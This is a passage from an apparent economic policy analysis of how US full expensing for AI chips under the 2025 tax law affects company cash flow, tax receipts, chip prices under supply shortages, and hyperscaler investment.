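An exemption for contracts already signed would weaken this protection. Lawmakers often include one so that companies don't lose a deduction they had counted on when they ordered. But if the exemption had no delivery deadline, a hyperscaler that expected the bill could order several years' worth of chips the day before the bill was introduced, even if it had no building or power for them yet.

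Under the IRS rules for the 2025 law, a company acquires an asset only once it has a binding contract. An order does not count while the company can still cancel it or is waiting for a condition to be met. This helped buyers in 2025. A company that ordered servers in December 2024 with a right to cancel until March counts as having acquired them in March, so it gets full expensing instead of the 40 percent bonus. If Congress used the same definition to end full expensing, orders that a company could still cancel on the cutoff date would not qualify, so the company would have to commit to chips it might not need to keep the deduction.

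Exemptions like this can also lead to long disputes. The 1986 tax reform exempted equipment covered by binding contracts and some supply contracts, and a power company was still arguing in court in 2005 over which of its equipment qualified (*FPL Group, Inc. v. Comm'r*).

A placed-in-service deadline is harder to meet, because a signed order is not enough and a company without a finished data center could not qualify. But a company whose data center was nearly finished would have a strong reason to rush the remaining work and install whatever chips it could get, even if a better model was due weeks later. The deadline also discourages long projects well before it arrives. House and Shapiro note that projects needing more than a year effectively got no subsidy in 2004, because they could not be finished in time. Congress gave an extra year only to some equipment with a tax schedule of at least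 ten years, which would exclude computers.

Lowering the bonus in steps would reduce the rush before each deadline, but the change would take longer. Doubt that Congress will keep to its schedule also reduces the rush. If a company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that full expensing will end, the expiry adds only about $8,700 to the expected gain from buying $1 million of chips in December, instead of $21,600.

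## Cash flow, borrowing and which AI companies can use the deductions

Full expensing is worth about 2 cents per dollar spent on chips once a company has paid the tax it postponed, but its effect on one year's tax bill can be several times larger. The cash it frees depends on how fast the company's spending is growing and whether the company has taxable profits.

### Why growing companies gain more cash

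A profitable company that spent $100 billion on chips every year would eventually owe the same tax under MACRS as under full expensing. After six years on MACRS, it would deduct $20 billion for this year's chips, $32 billion for last year's and smaller amounts for older ones, for a total of $100 billion. Under full expensing, it would deduct the same total, all for this year's chips.

If spending is growing, the older purchases are smaller and MACRS deductions fall behind. With growth at a yearly rate g, they come to the following share of this year's spending:

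m = 0.20 + 0.32/(1 + g) + 0.192/(1 + g)² + 0.1152/(1 + g)³ + 0.1152/(1 + g)⁴ + 0.0576/(1 + g)⁵

Under regular depreciation, a company's deductions in a given year equal a fraction m of that year's spending. Full expensing raises that fraction to 1, so at a 21 percent tax rate it saves the company 0.21 × (1 − m) that year for each dollar spent. If spending grows 50 percent a year, m is 0.563 and the company keeps an extra 9.2 cents per dollar.

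| Yearly change in chip spending | MACRS deductions per $100 spent this year | Tax saved this year by full expensing |
|---|---:|---:|
| −20% | $158 | −$12.20 |
| 0% | $100 | $0 |
| +20% | $75 | $5.30 |
| +50% | $56 | $9.20 |
| +80% | $47 | $11.10 |

These figures compare companies that have used one system or the other for at least six years. A company saves more in the first years after it switches to full deduction, because it deducts its new chips in full while still writing off the old ones. Whatever its growth rate, it saves $16.80 per $100 of spending in the first year compared with MACRS, or $10.10 compared with the 40 percent bonus. If spending then stays flat, the saving compared with MACRS falls to $10.10 in the second year and to zero in the sixth.

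In total, a company with flat spending gets about $38 for every $100 it spends in a year. This money is in effect an interest-free loan from the government, which the company keeps as long as it goes on buying at the same rate. At a 7 percent return, having the $38 is worth about $2.60 a year, or 2.6 cents per dollar of annual spending, which is close to the 2.3 cents from the present-value calculation.

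The company repays the loan when its spending falls. If its chip purchases have grown by 50 percent a year to $100 billion and then drop to $50 billion, it could deduct $64 billion that year under MACRS, mostly for earlier purchases. Under full expensing it could deduct only $50 billion, so it would pay $3 billion more in tax. Its tax bill would be higher under full expensing if purchases dropped to anything below about $68 billion. Full expensing therefore increases a company's cash flow in a boom and reduces it in a slump, when raising money may be hardest.

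### Company tax bills and federal receipts

Amazon's tax bill fell from $9 billion in 2024 to $1.2 billion in 2025, according to *Corporate Investment Is Undermined by Tax Rules*, an article from the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes. Amazon still reported an effective tax rate of 19.6 percent for 2025. Accounting rules require a company to count postponed tax as an expense now, so deferring a payment hardly changes the reported rate.

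Deductions for chips account for only part of the drop in Amazon's tax bill. From 2022, companies had to deduct their research costs over five years. The 2025 tax law let them deduct new domestic research costs immediately and take their remaining deductions for 2022 to 2024 sooner. A technology company with a large research budget would have paid less tax in 2025 even if it had bought no servers.

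Other large companies also paid little. *Corporate America Paid Less Than Ever in 2025*, from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank critical of corporate tax breaks, reports that 706 profitable corporations paid an average federal tax rate of 10.4 percent and that 114 of them paid nothing. Groz (2026), in *The Companies That Got $83 Billion in Tax Breaks Last Year*, attributes nearly half of all corporate tax breaks in 2025 to companies tied to the data center buildout. Figures for a single year are a poor measure of the lasting cost, because a tax payment deferred until 2028 lowers the 2025 total as much as one that is never made.

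Federal corporate income tax receipts fell too. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* (2026) recorded a drop of $22 billion, or 16 percent, over the first four months of the fiscal year, which began in October 2025. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) put the drop at $58 billion, or 23 percent, through April. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), using CBO's estimates, reported a drop of $86 billion, or 24 percent, after nine months. NTU's statement that corporate receipts were at record highs does not fit these numbers.

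CBO attributes the early drop to the larger deductions that the 2025 tax law allowed for certain investments, which reduced some companies' estimated payments. Receipts would otherwise have grown, so the comparison with a year earlier understates the law's effect on revenue. But the drop also reflects the research deductions and equipment bought by every other industry, so it is a poor measure of the revenue lost to deductions for AI chips.

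Tariffs probably also contributed. Customs duties rose by $130 billion between October and April, and a company that cannot pass a tariff on to its customers has less profit to tax. If companies subject to the corporate tax had absorbed the entire increase, they would have owed about $27 billion less in tax, nearly half of the shortfall at that point. The true figure must be lower, because customers and suppliers bore some of the cost.

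Part of the drop should also be temporary. Companies paid tax in the spring of 2025 under the old rules, and because the new law was backdated, they could then reduce later payments to make up the difference. York likewise estimates that the permanent write-off will cost the government most in its first years.

### The minimum tax and Meta's $16 billion charge

The corporate alternative minimum tax could in principle take some of this cash back. It applies to companies whose book profits average more than $1 billion a year. They pay the larger of the ordinary tax, which is 21 percent of taxable income, and 15 percent of their adjusted book profits.

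The minimum tax starts from book profits, but a company replaces book depreciation with tax depreciation when it calculates its adjusted profits, so it still deducts the full price of its chips in the first year. NTU argues that starting from book profits works against both full expensing and the research deductions, but for equipment this is mostly wrong.

The statute makes no such replacement for research. This matters little for new research, which companies generally expense at once in their accounts. The problem is research from 2022 to 2024, which companies have already deducted in their accounts but not yet in full on their tax returns. The remaining deductions reduce taxable income but not adjusted book profits.

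In the following example a company buys $40 billion of chips and has $15 billion of old research costs left to deduct:

| Billions of dollars | Ordinary tax | Minimum tax |
|---|---:|---:|
| Profit before depreciation | 60 | 60 |
| Deduction for chips | −40 | −40 |
| Research costs left from 2022 to 2024 | −15 | none |
| Amount taxed | 5 | 20 |
| Tax, at 21% or 15% | 1.05 | 3.00 |

The company pays $3 billion. Without the deductions for old research costs, it would have owed $4.2 billion in ordinary tax, so they save it $1.2 billion instead of the $3.15 billion it might have expected.

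Meta had this problem on a larger scale. Companies record expected future tax savings as deferred tax assets. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta removed $16 billion of these assets from its accounts because, as NTU explains, the minimum tax might prevent the company from ever using them. The charge raised Meta's reported tax rate to 87 percent for the quarter and 30 percent for the year.

Meta paid the government less than that. Its federal income tax for 2025 was 3.5 percent of its profits, according to ITEP's *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*. A company can pay less than 15 percent of its reported profit despite the 15 percent minimum tax because the minimum applies after the company deducts the cost of its equipment. If the company in the example records $10 billion of book depreciation, it reports a profit of $50 billion, and its $3 billion of minimum tax is only 6 percent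 of that profit. NTU puts total payments of the minimum tax at just over $500 million, compared with an original estimate of roughly $35 billion.

The Treasury has since loosened the minimum tax. A rule that lets a company subtract its older research costs from adjusted profits would restore some of the assets Meta wrote off and lower Meta's tax in any year when the minimum applied.

The minimum tax also slightly weakens the incentive to buy chips. A company subject to it saves 15 cents instead of 21 cents in tax this year for each extra dollar it spends on them. The other 6 cents become a credit that the company can use only once its ordinary tax exceeds the minimum again. If that never happens, full expensing lowers the yearly user cost of chips by 1.9 percent instead of 2.8 percent, compared with MACRS.

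### Meta's research credit

Meta has also claimed the research tax credit for equipment in its AI data centers, according to ITEP's description of a September 30, 2026, *New York Times* article. A credit reduces the tax itself instead of taxable income. If the claim succeeds, Meta will avoid some tax permanently, whereas full expensing only postpones it.

The research credit could be worth considerably more than full expensing. Under a simplified method open to any company, the credit equals 14 percent of the amount by which research spending exceeds half of its average over the previous three years. An extra $1 million of qualifying spending adds $140,000 to the credit at first, but it also raises the average for the next three years, which reduces later credits. The company must also give up some deductions in exchange. After those adjustments, the credit is worth about $62,000 at a 7 percent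 discount rate, compared with $23,000 for full expensing on the same purchase.

Most data center equipment probably does not qualify for the research credit. The Internal Revenue Code lets companies count research supplies and some payments for renting computers toward the credit, but supplies cannot include depreciable property, such as servers. ITEP objects that the credit was meant to encourage experiments, not to pay for whatever equipment a technology company needs. A company could reply that training a new AI model is an experiment, but that argument would be weak for chips used to answer customers' questions or choose advertisements. Meta is already in a long dispute with the Internal Revenue Service over whether more than $4 billion of its chief executive's pay counts as research.

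### Companies with no profits to tax

A young AI developer or neocloud may have no taxable profit, in which case a deduction saves it no tax that year. The company adds the deduction to its losses and carries them forward to use against later profits, but the government pays no interest for the delay.

Full expensing loses most of its value while a company owes no tax, because the slower MACRS deductions also accumulate until the company can use them. The next table shows how much value full expensing adds over MACRS alone for companies that begin to owe tax in different years. It assumes a 7 percent discount rate and ample profits from the year each company begins to owe tax.

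| First year in which the company owes tax | Value of full expensing on $1 million of chips |
|---|---:|
| Year 1 (the year of purchase) | $23,100 |
| Year 2 | $12,200 |
| Year 3 | $6,000 |
| Year 4 | $2,500 |
| Year 6 | $0 |

By the sixth year, the company would have accumulated the same total deductions under MACRS. Full expensing can leave it worse off, because losses from earlier years can offset only 80 percent of a later year's taxable income, while the current year's ordinary depreciation has no such limit. A company that expects profits soon may therefore do better by declining bonus depreciation. This fits Zwick and Mahon's finding that companies without taxable income did not respond to earlier write-offs.

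Full expensing also widens the gap in tax savings between profitable and unprofitable buyers of the same chips. On a $1 million purchase, a hyperscaler gets tax savings worth $210,000 today, while a developer that first owes tax in year four gets savings worth $171,400 today. The difference is $38,600, compared with $18,000 under MACRS.

### Renting chips from a company that pays tax

Leasing lets an unprofitable company share in the benefit. A profitable company buys the chips, takes the deduction and rents them out for less than it otherwise would need to. For $1 million of chips and the 7 percent return used earlier, full expensing lowers the annual rent that covers the owner's costs from $380,800 to $370,000. An ordinary cloud contract works the same way because the cloud company owns the hardware.

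Such a lease saves less tax than the $38,600 gap suggests, because the owner pays tax on the rent as it comes in, while the developer cannot use its deduction for that rent until year four. If the chips earn rent for six years and the rent falls by 30 percent a year, leasing saves the two companies together about $15,400 in present value, compared with the developer owning the chips. Under MACRS, the same lease would cost them about $5,200 in extra tax, because the owner's deductions would come little sooner than the taxable rent. Full expensing therefore gives profitable companies a tax reason to own the chips that unprofitable ones use.

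The developer may not receive the saving. If customers are competing for scarce chips, the owner can charge what they are willing to pay and keep the tax benefit. To claim the deduction, the owner must also generally bear the risk of the chips losing value. If the user bears that risk and can buy the chips for a token sum at the end of the lease, tax authorities treat the lease as a loan and the user gets the deduction.

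Neoclouds rent chips out, but a neocloud with no taxable profit cannot use the immediate deduction, so it has no tax saving to pass on to customers. It could instead lease its chips from a bank or another investor that does pay tax, though the investor would want a share of the saving.

### Why borrowed money can produce a negative tax rate

Under full expensing, a profitable company that borrows to buy chips may be able to deduct the interest on its loan as well as the price of the chips. If so, it may have nothing left to tax, and the government gets no return on the 21 percent of the price that it in effect contributed.

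Consider $1 million of chips that lose 30 percent of their value each year, bought with money borrowed at 7 percent. The deduction saves $210,000 in tax, so the company borrows the other $790,000 and pays $55,300 a year in interest. If the chips earn $355,300 a year, the company can spend $300,000 on replacements and pay the interest with the remaining $55,300. It owes no tax, because it deducts both amounts. The chips have returned 5.5 percent of their price while the lenders have received 7 percent on their loan. The marginal effective tax rate is

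(5.53 − 7)/5.53 = −27%

The same method gives these results for other cases, if lenders and shareholders both require 7 percent:

| How the company pays for $1 million of chips | Yearly user cost under MACRS | Effective tax rate | Yearly user cost with full expensing | Effective tax rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shareholders' money | $380,800 | 13% | $370,000 | 0% |
| Borrowed money | $363,700 | −10% | $355,300 | −27% |

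The Congressional Research Service, using a fuller model, estimates that the tax rate on debt-financed corporate equipment is −21.2 percent under the 2025 tax law, compared with −10.7 percent under the 40 percent bonus. It says the rates are also negative because companies deduct their interest while most recipients pay no tax on it, many because they hold the debt in retirement accounts. Corporations in the model finance 32 percent of their investment with debt, and at that mix the tax rate on equipment is 3.3 percent.

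Thomas Brosy and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center, a research group, estimate a tax rate of −46 percent for computer equipment, according to Pomerleau (2026), in *What a Negative 46 Percent Tax Rate Means (And Does Not Mean)*. With a 7 percent required return and chips that lose 30 percent of their value a year, this rate would mean that the chips need to return 4.8 percent before tax instead of 7. Their total yearly cost would be only 6 percent lower than without taxes, so the rate does not mean that the government pays 46 percent of the price.

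Even so, a negative tax rate can make a bad investment profitable. A company that borrows at 7 percent to buy chips that return 6 percent before tax would lose money if there were no taxes, but it makes money under the current rules. Gale, Looney and Patel (2026) warn in *Corporate tax reform in the wake of the 2025 tax law* of wasteful projects that companies undertake only for the tax benefit. They would keep full expensing and end the interest deduction, which would bring the corporate tax rate on new investment to zero however the company financed it.

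Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (November 2026) argues that the tax code increases financial risk by subsidizing corporate borrowing for data centers. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centers could require investment of 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032, with a growing share of the money coming from debt structures that hide the real risk.

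The argument is right that the tax code favors debt, but this is because of the interest deduction, which is much older than the AI boom, and not because of full expensing. Under MACRS, borrowing instead of using shareholders' money lowers the user cost of $1 million of chips by $17,100 a year. With full expensing, borrowing lowers it by $14,700, because the immediate tax saving leaves the company with less to borrow. Full expensing makes chips cheaper with either kind of financing.

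### The limit on interest deductions

The 2025 tax law also made borrowing more attractive by loosening the limit on how much interest a company can deduct. From 2022 the limit was 30 percent of earnings before interest and taxes. It is now 30 percent of earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, as it was through 2021. Companies carry any interest above the limit forward to later years.

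The older limit on interest deductions was based on earnings after depreciation, so full expensing would have lowered it. If a company bought $1 million of chips and deducted the full price that year, the deduction would have been far larger than what the chips earned. A company that was expanding quickly might have been unable to deduct any interest. The current limit is based on earnings before depreciation, so the write-off doesn't affect it. Chips that earn $355,300 a year allow $106,600 of interest deductions, nearly twice the $55,300 of interest in the example.

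The limit can still affect a neocloud. One with no taxable profit gets no immediate tax saving, so it has to borrow the full $1 million. At an interest rate of 10 percent, it would pay $100,000 a year in interest, and it could deduct all of that only if the chips earned at least $333,000 a year. A moderate fall in rents would push it over the limit. Until it has taxable profits, the interest it can deduct only adds to its losses. The strongly negative tax rates therefore apply more to a profitable hyperscaler that borrows than to a neocloud that depends on debt.

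## Whether a tax cut buys more chips when chips and power are scarce

The calculations so far assumed that the price of a chip was fixed and that a company could buy as many as it wanted. Neither assumption held in 2026. When suppliers can't produce more, buyers who get a tax cut bid against each other for the same chips, and the price can rise until it cancels out the whole tax saving.

### How a subsidy to buyers turns into a higher price

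The pass-through rate is the share of a subsidy that goes to the seller through a higher price. It depends on the elasticities of supply and demand. The supply elasticity, ε, is the percentage rise in output when the seller's price rises by 1 percent. The demand elasticity, η, is the percentage rise in purchases when the buyer's after-tax cost falls by 1 percent.

Suppose a subsidy lowers the buyer's cost by s percent and the seller's price then rises by x percent. Sellers want to supply εx percent more, and buyers want to purchase η(s − x) percent more. The price settles where the two are equal:

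x = s × η/(ε + η)

Full expensing lowers the after-tax cost of a chip by 2.8 percent compared with MACRS. The example below sets η to 2.4, the short-run response in Chodorow-Reich's model for equipment that ages as fast as AI chips.

| Supply | Rise in chip price | Rise in chips sold | Share of the subsidy that sellers get |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inelastic (ε = 0.2) | 2.6% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Elastic (ε = 10) | 0.5% | 5.4% | 19% |

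In a $100 billion market with inelastic supply, buyers would pay about $2.6 billion more for the chips they would have bought anyway.

The formula assumes many competing sellers, but AI chips come from only a few. A dominant seller can keep part of a subsidy even if it could easily produce more. In the simplest textbook case, with a straight-line demand curve and constant production costs, it raises its price by half the subsidy.

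A seller may also keep its price below what buyers would pay and choose which buyers get chips. Those buyers then keep the tax saving, but they still get no more chips.

### What earlier tax breaks did to equipment prices

*Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (Goolsbee 1998) provides the best-known evidence that suppliers capture these subsidies. It tracks the prices of different types of US equipment from 1962 to 1988, when Congress repeatedly changed the investment tax credit and depreciation schedules. A tax credit makes companies want more equipment without directly changing what it costs to make, so how prices respond should show how easily manufacturers can expand production.

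Goolsbee found that a 10 percent tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent. On a $1 million machine with a $100,000 credit, the manufacturer would have charged $35,000 to $70,000 more. The increase lasted several years, and wages rose for the workers who made the equipment. Goolsbee estimated a short-run supply elasticity of around 1. Prices rose most for equipment with long order backlogs or little competition from imports.

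Other economists soon disputed this. Whelan (1999) argued that the tax changes coincided with changes in equipment makers' own costs, and found no link between tax incentives and prices after controlling for those costs. Hassett and Hubbard (1998), in *Are Investment Incentives Blunted by Changes in Prices of Capital Goods?*, concluded that most countries, probably including the United States, can buy more equipment on the world market without driving up its price.

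The most thorough reply is *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives* by House, Mocanu and Shapiro (2017). They reproduced Goolsbee's result with the original data and years, but it largely disappeared when they used revised data and extended the period to 1959–2009. Their main estimates of the price effect are close to zero. A subsidy worth 1 percent of the price raised equipment purchases by 1.8 to 2 percent but US production by only 1.1 to 1.2 percent, and imports supplied part of the difference. Equipment imports grew from less than 5 percent of US equipment investment in 1967 to more than half in 2015.

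House and colleagues also describe a 2010 study by Jesse Edgerton that avoids having to separate tax changes from other events. High housing, crop and oil prices in the mid-2000s increased demand for construction, farm and mining equipment. Manufacturers produced more of this equipment, yet its prices barely rose.

A price increase does not always mean that a subsidy failed. House and Shapiro showed that the price of a very long-lived asset should rise by the full value of a temporary subsidy, no matter how easily supply can expand. This matters little for chips under a permanent rule, because chips are short-lived and the subsidy is not temporary.

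The later research is more convincing than Goolsbee's for ordinary equipment, but it is a poor guide to AI chips. House and colleagues left computers out of their price estimates because technological progress changes computer prices so much. Imports also kept prices down because foreign factories had spare capacity to supply American buyers, whereas the foreign factories that make AI chips are the bottleneck. Goolsbee's finding about order backlogs may be the closest match to the market for AI chips.

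### Chips, packaging and memory

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, including Nvidia's. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei called the gap between demand and supply very large. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that by October TSMC still could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders as TSMC expanded.

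Within a year, TSMC can convert some older production lines and get more wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) out of its existing factories. A new factory takes two to three years to build (techsoda, 2026, *TSMC Q1 Earnings*). The company's second Arizona factory should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and another in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Developing a new generation of chip technology and bringing it to high volume takes five to seven years.

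Processors then need advanced packaging, which joins them to memory chips in a single unit. Wei said in July that packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts TSMC's packaging capacity at an estimated 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with 260,000 planned by 2028. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports that packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive. HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) reports that new packaging plants need three years to reach full output and that TSMC may raise packaging prices by up to 20 percent.

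Packaging capacity may grow by half in 2027, but this does not make supply elastic. TSMC planned the expansion because it expected years of strong demand, and it says it is already building as fast as it can. If a tax cut led buyers to offer 3 percent more, TSMC would probably produce very little extra over the next year or two.

High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor, is also scarce. Manufacturers can shift some production from ordinary memory within months, but that leaves less for phones and personal computers. A lasting increase in supply requires new factories, which take years to build. Memory prices have adjusted more freely than TSMC's. Wei cited a memory company's 86 percent gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. TSMC's was 67.7 percent.

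Wei also said that TSMC avoids sudden large price increases because its customers could not survive them. It allocates wafers among customers instead, so the shortage leads partly to longer waits rather than higher prices. Cloud companies may still lose their tax savings, since Nvidia can charge them more for the finished chips. Smaller suppliers have been less restrained than TSMC. Chen (2026), in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*, reports price increases at packaging firms and at factories that make older kinds of chips.

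### Power, equipment and permission to build

A company with enough chips still needs electricity to run them. Processing a grid connection request and approving the related transmission work takes an average of five years, according to Dorsey and Wagoner (2026) in *Slowing Data Center Construction Signals the Need for Pro-Growth Reforms*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. About 10,300 power plant and battery projects were waiting for a connection at the end of 2024, and the delay limits how quickly new electricity supply can reach data centers.

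Some developers avoid the wait by generating power on site, but they often have to wait for equipment instead. By 2025, manufacturers of large gas turbines were taking orders for delivery near the end of the decade, and buyers of large transformers commonly waited two years or more. Manufacturers can add shifts and expand existing plants, but they have been cautious about building new ones because earlier booms in turbine orders ended abruptly. Smaller engines and fuel cells can arrive sooner, but their electricity usually costs more per unit.

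Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. Dorsey and Wagoner count at least 54 local moratoriums on data centers and 12 states where legislators have proposed one. They also cite a March 2026 poll in which 65 percent of Americans opposed data center construction in their own communities. While a moratorium lasts, a developer can't build a new site in that town at any price. It can go elsewhere, but it has to start again with land, permits and a grid connection.

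The same article attributes part of the slowdown in construction to deadlines in the 2025 tax law's write-off for buildings. That explanation is doubtful, because the write-off is for factories, and data centers do not appear to qualify.

If powered sites are the main shortage, the tax saving on chips can go to landowners, even though the law gives land no subsidy. According to Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt data center contains $30 billion of computing hardware. Full expensing of that hardware is worth about $700 million more than MACRS depreciation. Companies competing for the only suitable site could each offer up to $700 million more for it and be no worse off than without the tax break. House and colleagues found some sign of this in their data. Tax incentives raised the prices of business structures but had little effect on equipment prices.

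Only the tightest of these limits holds back working computing capacity at any one time. Wei said TSMC checks the progress of customers' buildings and racks to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. If power became the tighter limit, more chips would add no working capacity until the sites were ready.

### What changes when new factories open

Over several years, high prices and long queues give suppliers a reason to expand. TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and in July it announced another $100 billion for Arizona. As new plants open, supply becomes more elastic, and more of any tax saving should go into additional chips instead of higher prices.

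The write-off probably explains little of this expansion. TSMC already earns a large margin on each wafer, so time limits its output more than profit does. It also has to judge demand many years ahead. Wei said that each customer's forecast is honest but the total is not the truth, so TSMC makes its own lower estimate. If a tax rule raised orders by a few percent, TSMC would find it hard to distinguish the increase from the optimism it already discounts.

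The 2025 write-off for factory buildings affects supply more directly, but factories take two to three years to build, so it would first affect chip output near the end of the decade. TSMC's second Arizona factory does not qualify because work on it began before the January 2025 cutoff.

How much the provision adds to world supply depends on whether it leads companies to build extra plants or to move planned ones to the United States. TSMC is building 13 factories in Taiwan over the next several years, and the US write-off does not cover them. Wei credited the Arizona expansion to support from American customers and governments, without singling out the tax rule.

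Full expensing also helps independent companies that build power plants. They still have to wait for turbines and grid connections, so this benefit will also take years to reach data centers.

### Ending full expensing during a shortage

If Congress returned chips to MACRS, buyers' after-tax cost would rise by 2.9 percent at the current price. With a fixed supply, the price would have to fall by 2.8 percent for buyers to take the same number of chips, and suppliers would bear the loss.

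Suppliers could easily afford to cut prices by 2.8 percent. If every company in the supply chain did so, TSMC's gross margin would fall from 67.7 percent to about 66.8 percent. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its margin fell even further, to 66.4 percent, while the company kept expanding. At such margins, TSMC would still want to sell every wafer it could make.

The price might not fall at all. With a demand elasticity of 2.4, a 2.9 percent increase in cost would reduce the number of chips companies want by about 7 percent. If they currently want at least 7 percent more than suppliers can deliver, the queue would get shorter but suppliers would still sell every chip. The cloud companies would pay more tax and install the same number of chips.

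However, some of those chips might go to different buyers. Suppliers sell worldwide, and a US tax increase would not directly affect foreign buyers. Suppose American data centers buy 70 percent of a fixed supply and foreign buyers respond to price as strongly as American ones. The chip price would then fall by about 2 percent, American purchases would fall by 2.1 percent and foreign purchases would rise by 4.9 percent. Within the United States, companies without taxable profits would also get a larger share of the chips, because they lose little when full expensing ends.

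All of this depends on the shortage continuing. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but is not sure whether it will dip before then. If demand fell and suppliers had idle capacity, supply would be much more elastic. Ending full expensing would then reduce chip purchases by 5 to 6 percent, based on the first table's figure for elastic supply.

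## How much AI investment since 2025 the tax law explains

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $246 billion on long-lived assets in 2024 and plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. The companies had announced much of this increase before Congress passed the law restoring full expensing in 2025, and the tax saving is small compared with the extra spending. Supporters of the law nevertheless credit it with the boom.

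### Spending before and after the law

| | Combined capital spending of the four companies | Bonus rate for new purchases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spent in 2023 | $151 billion | 80% |
| Spent in 2024 | $246 billion | 60% |
| Planned for 2025, as of February 2025 | over $320 billion | 40% |
| Planned for 2025, later that year | nearly $400 billion | 100% |
| Spent in 2025 | $410 billion | 100% |
| Planned for 2026, as of February 2026 | over $630 billion | 100% |
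| Planned for 2026, as of April 2026 | $725 billion | 100% |
| Planned for 2026, as of October 2026 | up to $740 billion | 100% |

The boom began while the tax treatment of chips was getting worse. According to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025), the four companies' spending rose 63 percent in 2024, the year the bonus rate fell from 80 to 60 percent. In February 2025, five months before the president signed the law, they planned to spend over $320 billion that year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the company's plan to "significant signals of demand".

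Companies raised their 2025 spending plans after the law passed. *Big Tech's $400 Billion AI Spending Spree Drives Valuations to New Highs* (Winkler, Rattner and Herrera) puts the 2025 total at nearly $400 billion, and *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the final figure as $410 billion. Companies had therefore announced nearly four fifths of their 2025 spending, about $320 billion, by February. Some may already have expected Congress to restore full expensing, so the law could explain part of even the February plans. The other $90 billion came from later revisions, and the law is one of several possible causes of those.

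Spending plans for 2026 changed substantially while the tax rule stayed the same. Fortune (2026) reported a total of more than $630 billion in February. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the total had risen to $740 billion by October. Part of that increase reflects higher prices. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its $190 billion April plan to more expensive memory and other components. By October, it had cut the plan to about $170 billion.

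These totals are worldwide and include land, buildings and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Companies also differ in how they count leased equipment. The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026) gives $410 billion for 2025 in its text, but the company figures in its table add up to $360 billion. The calculations below use $410 billion, so planned growth for 2026 is about 80 percent.

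### The tax effect in days of delay

Putting chips back on MACRS would raise their user cost by 2.93 percent, assuming a 7 percent discount rate and a 21 percent tax rate. If spending falls by e percent for each 1 percent rise in the user cost, the share of spending lost is

1 − 1.0293^(−e)

When spending is growing, a company that spends slightly less is in the position it would otherwise have reached slightly earlier. At a yearly growth rate g, the delay in days is

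365 × e × ln(1.0293)/ln(1 + g)

MACRS is the right comparison for 2027 and later. In 2026 the old law would still have allowed a 20 percent bonus, so full expensing saves less, and the figure in both formulas becomes 1.0234. The table uses three published estimates of e and a growth rate of 80 percent:

| Fall in spending for a 1 percent rise in user cost | Spending lost under MACRS | Delay | Spending lost under a 20 percent bonus | Delay |
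|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 percent (Congressional Research Service, midpoint) | 1.7% | 11 days | 1.4% | 9 days |
| 2.11 percent (Hartley and colleagues) | 5.9% | 38 days | 4.8% | 30 days |
| 4.4 percent (Zwick and Mahon, largest companies) | 11.9% | 79 days | 9.7% | 63 days |

With the first estimate, chips that a company would have bought by December 1 arrive by December 12 under MACRS. The delay stays the same from year to year as long as growth continues at the same rate. MACRS reduces the $740 billion in spending by about $13 billion with the first estimate and $44 billion with the second.

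The figure in the bottom row is probably too high for chips because it describes equipment in general. Chodorow-Reich's model gives 2.4 percent for equipment that ages as fast as AI chips, which implies a 43-day delay.

For 2025, when the old law offered a 40 percent bonus, the same method and the first two estimates imply that full expensing added $4 billion to $15 billion to spending. The companies spent $90 billion more that year than they had planned in February.

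All these figures assume that the companies spend their whole budget on chips for US data centers, have enough taxable profit to use every deduction, and can get everything they order at an unchanged price. The first assumption overstates the effect because equipment used mainly abroad gets no bonus depreciation. The last also overstates it because chips and power are in short supply. Microsoft told investors in April that it expected to remain short of capacity through at least the end of 2026.

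The comparison with the old law also leaves out the small incentive companies would have had to buy in 2026, before the bonus dropped from 20 percent to zero in 2027. Including it would cut the 2026 difference in user cost from 2.3 to 1.2 percent and roughly halve the figures in the last two columns.

The first two MACRS delays lengthen to 20 and 70 days if companies discount their deductions at 15 percent instead of 7. Slower growth also lengthens the delays, because a company takes longer to make up the same percentage. At 20 percent growth, the two delays would be 35 and 122 days, although the spending lost would still be 1.7 and 5.9 percent.

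### If the companies need the cash

A company that has trouble raising money may respond more to the tax it avoids this year than to the lasting value of the tax saving, which is much smaller.

Suppose 60 percent of the four companies' spending in 2025 and 2026 is US equipment that qualifies for the write-off. In 2026 they deduct the full $444 billion they spend on this equipment. Under the old law, they would have deducted 36 percent of it, plus 19.2 percent of the $246 billion they spent in 2025, for a total of $207 billion. The extra $237 billion of deductions lowers their 2026 tax by about $50 billion.

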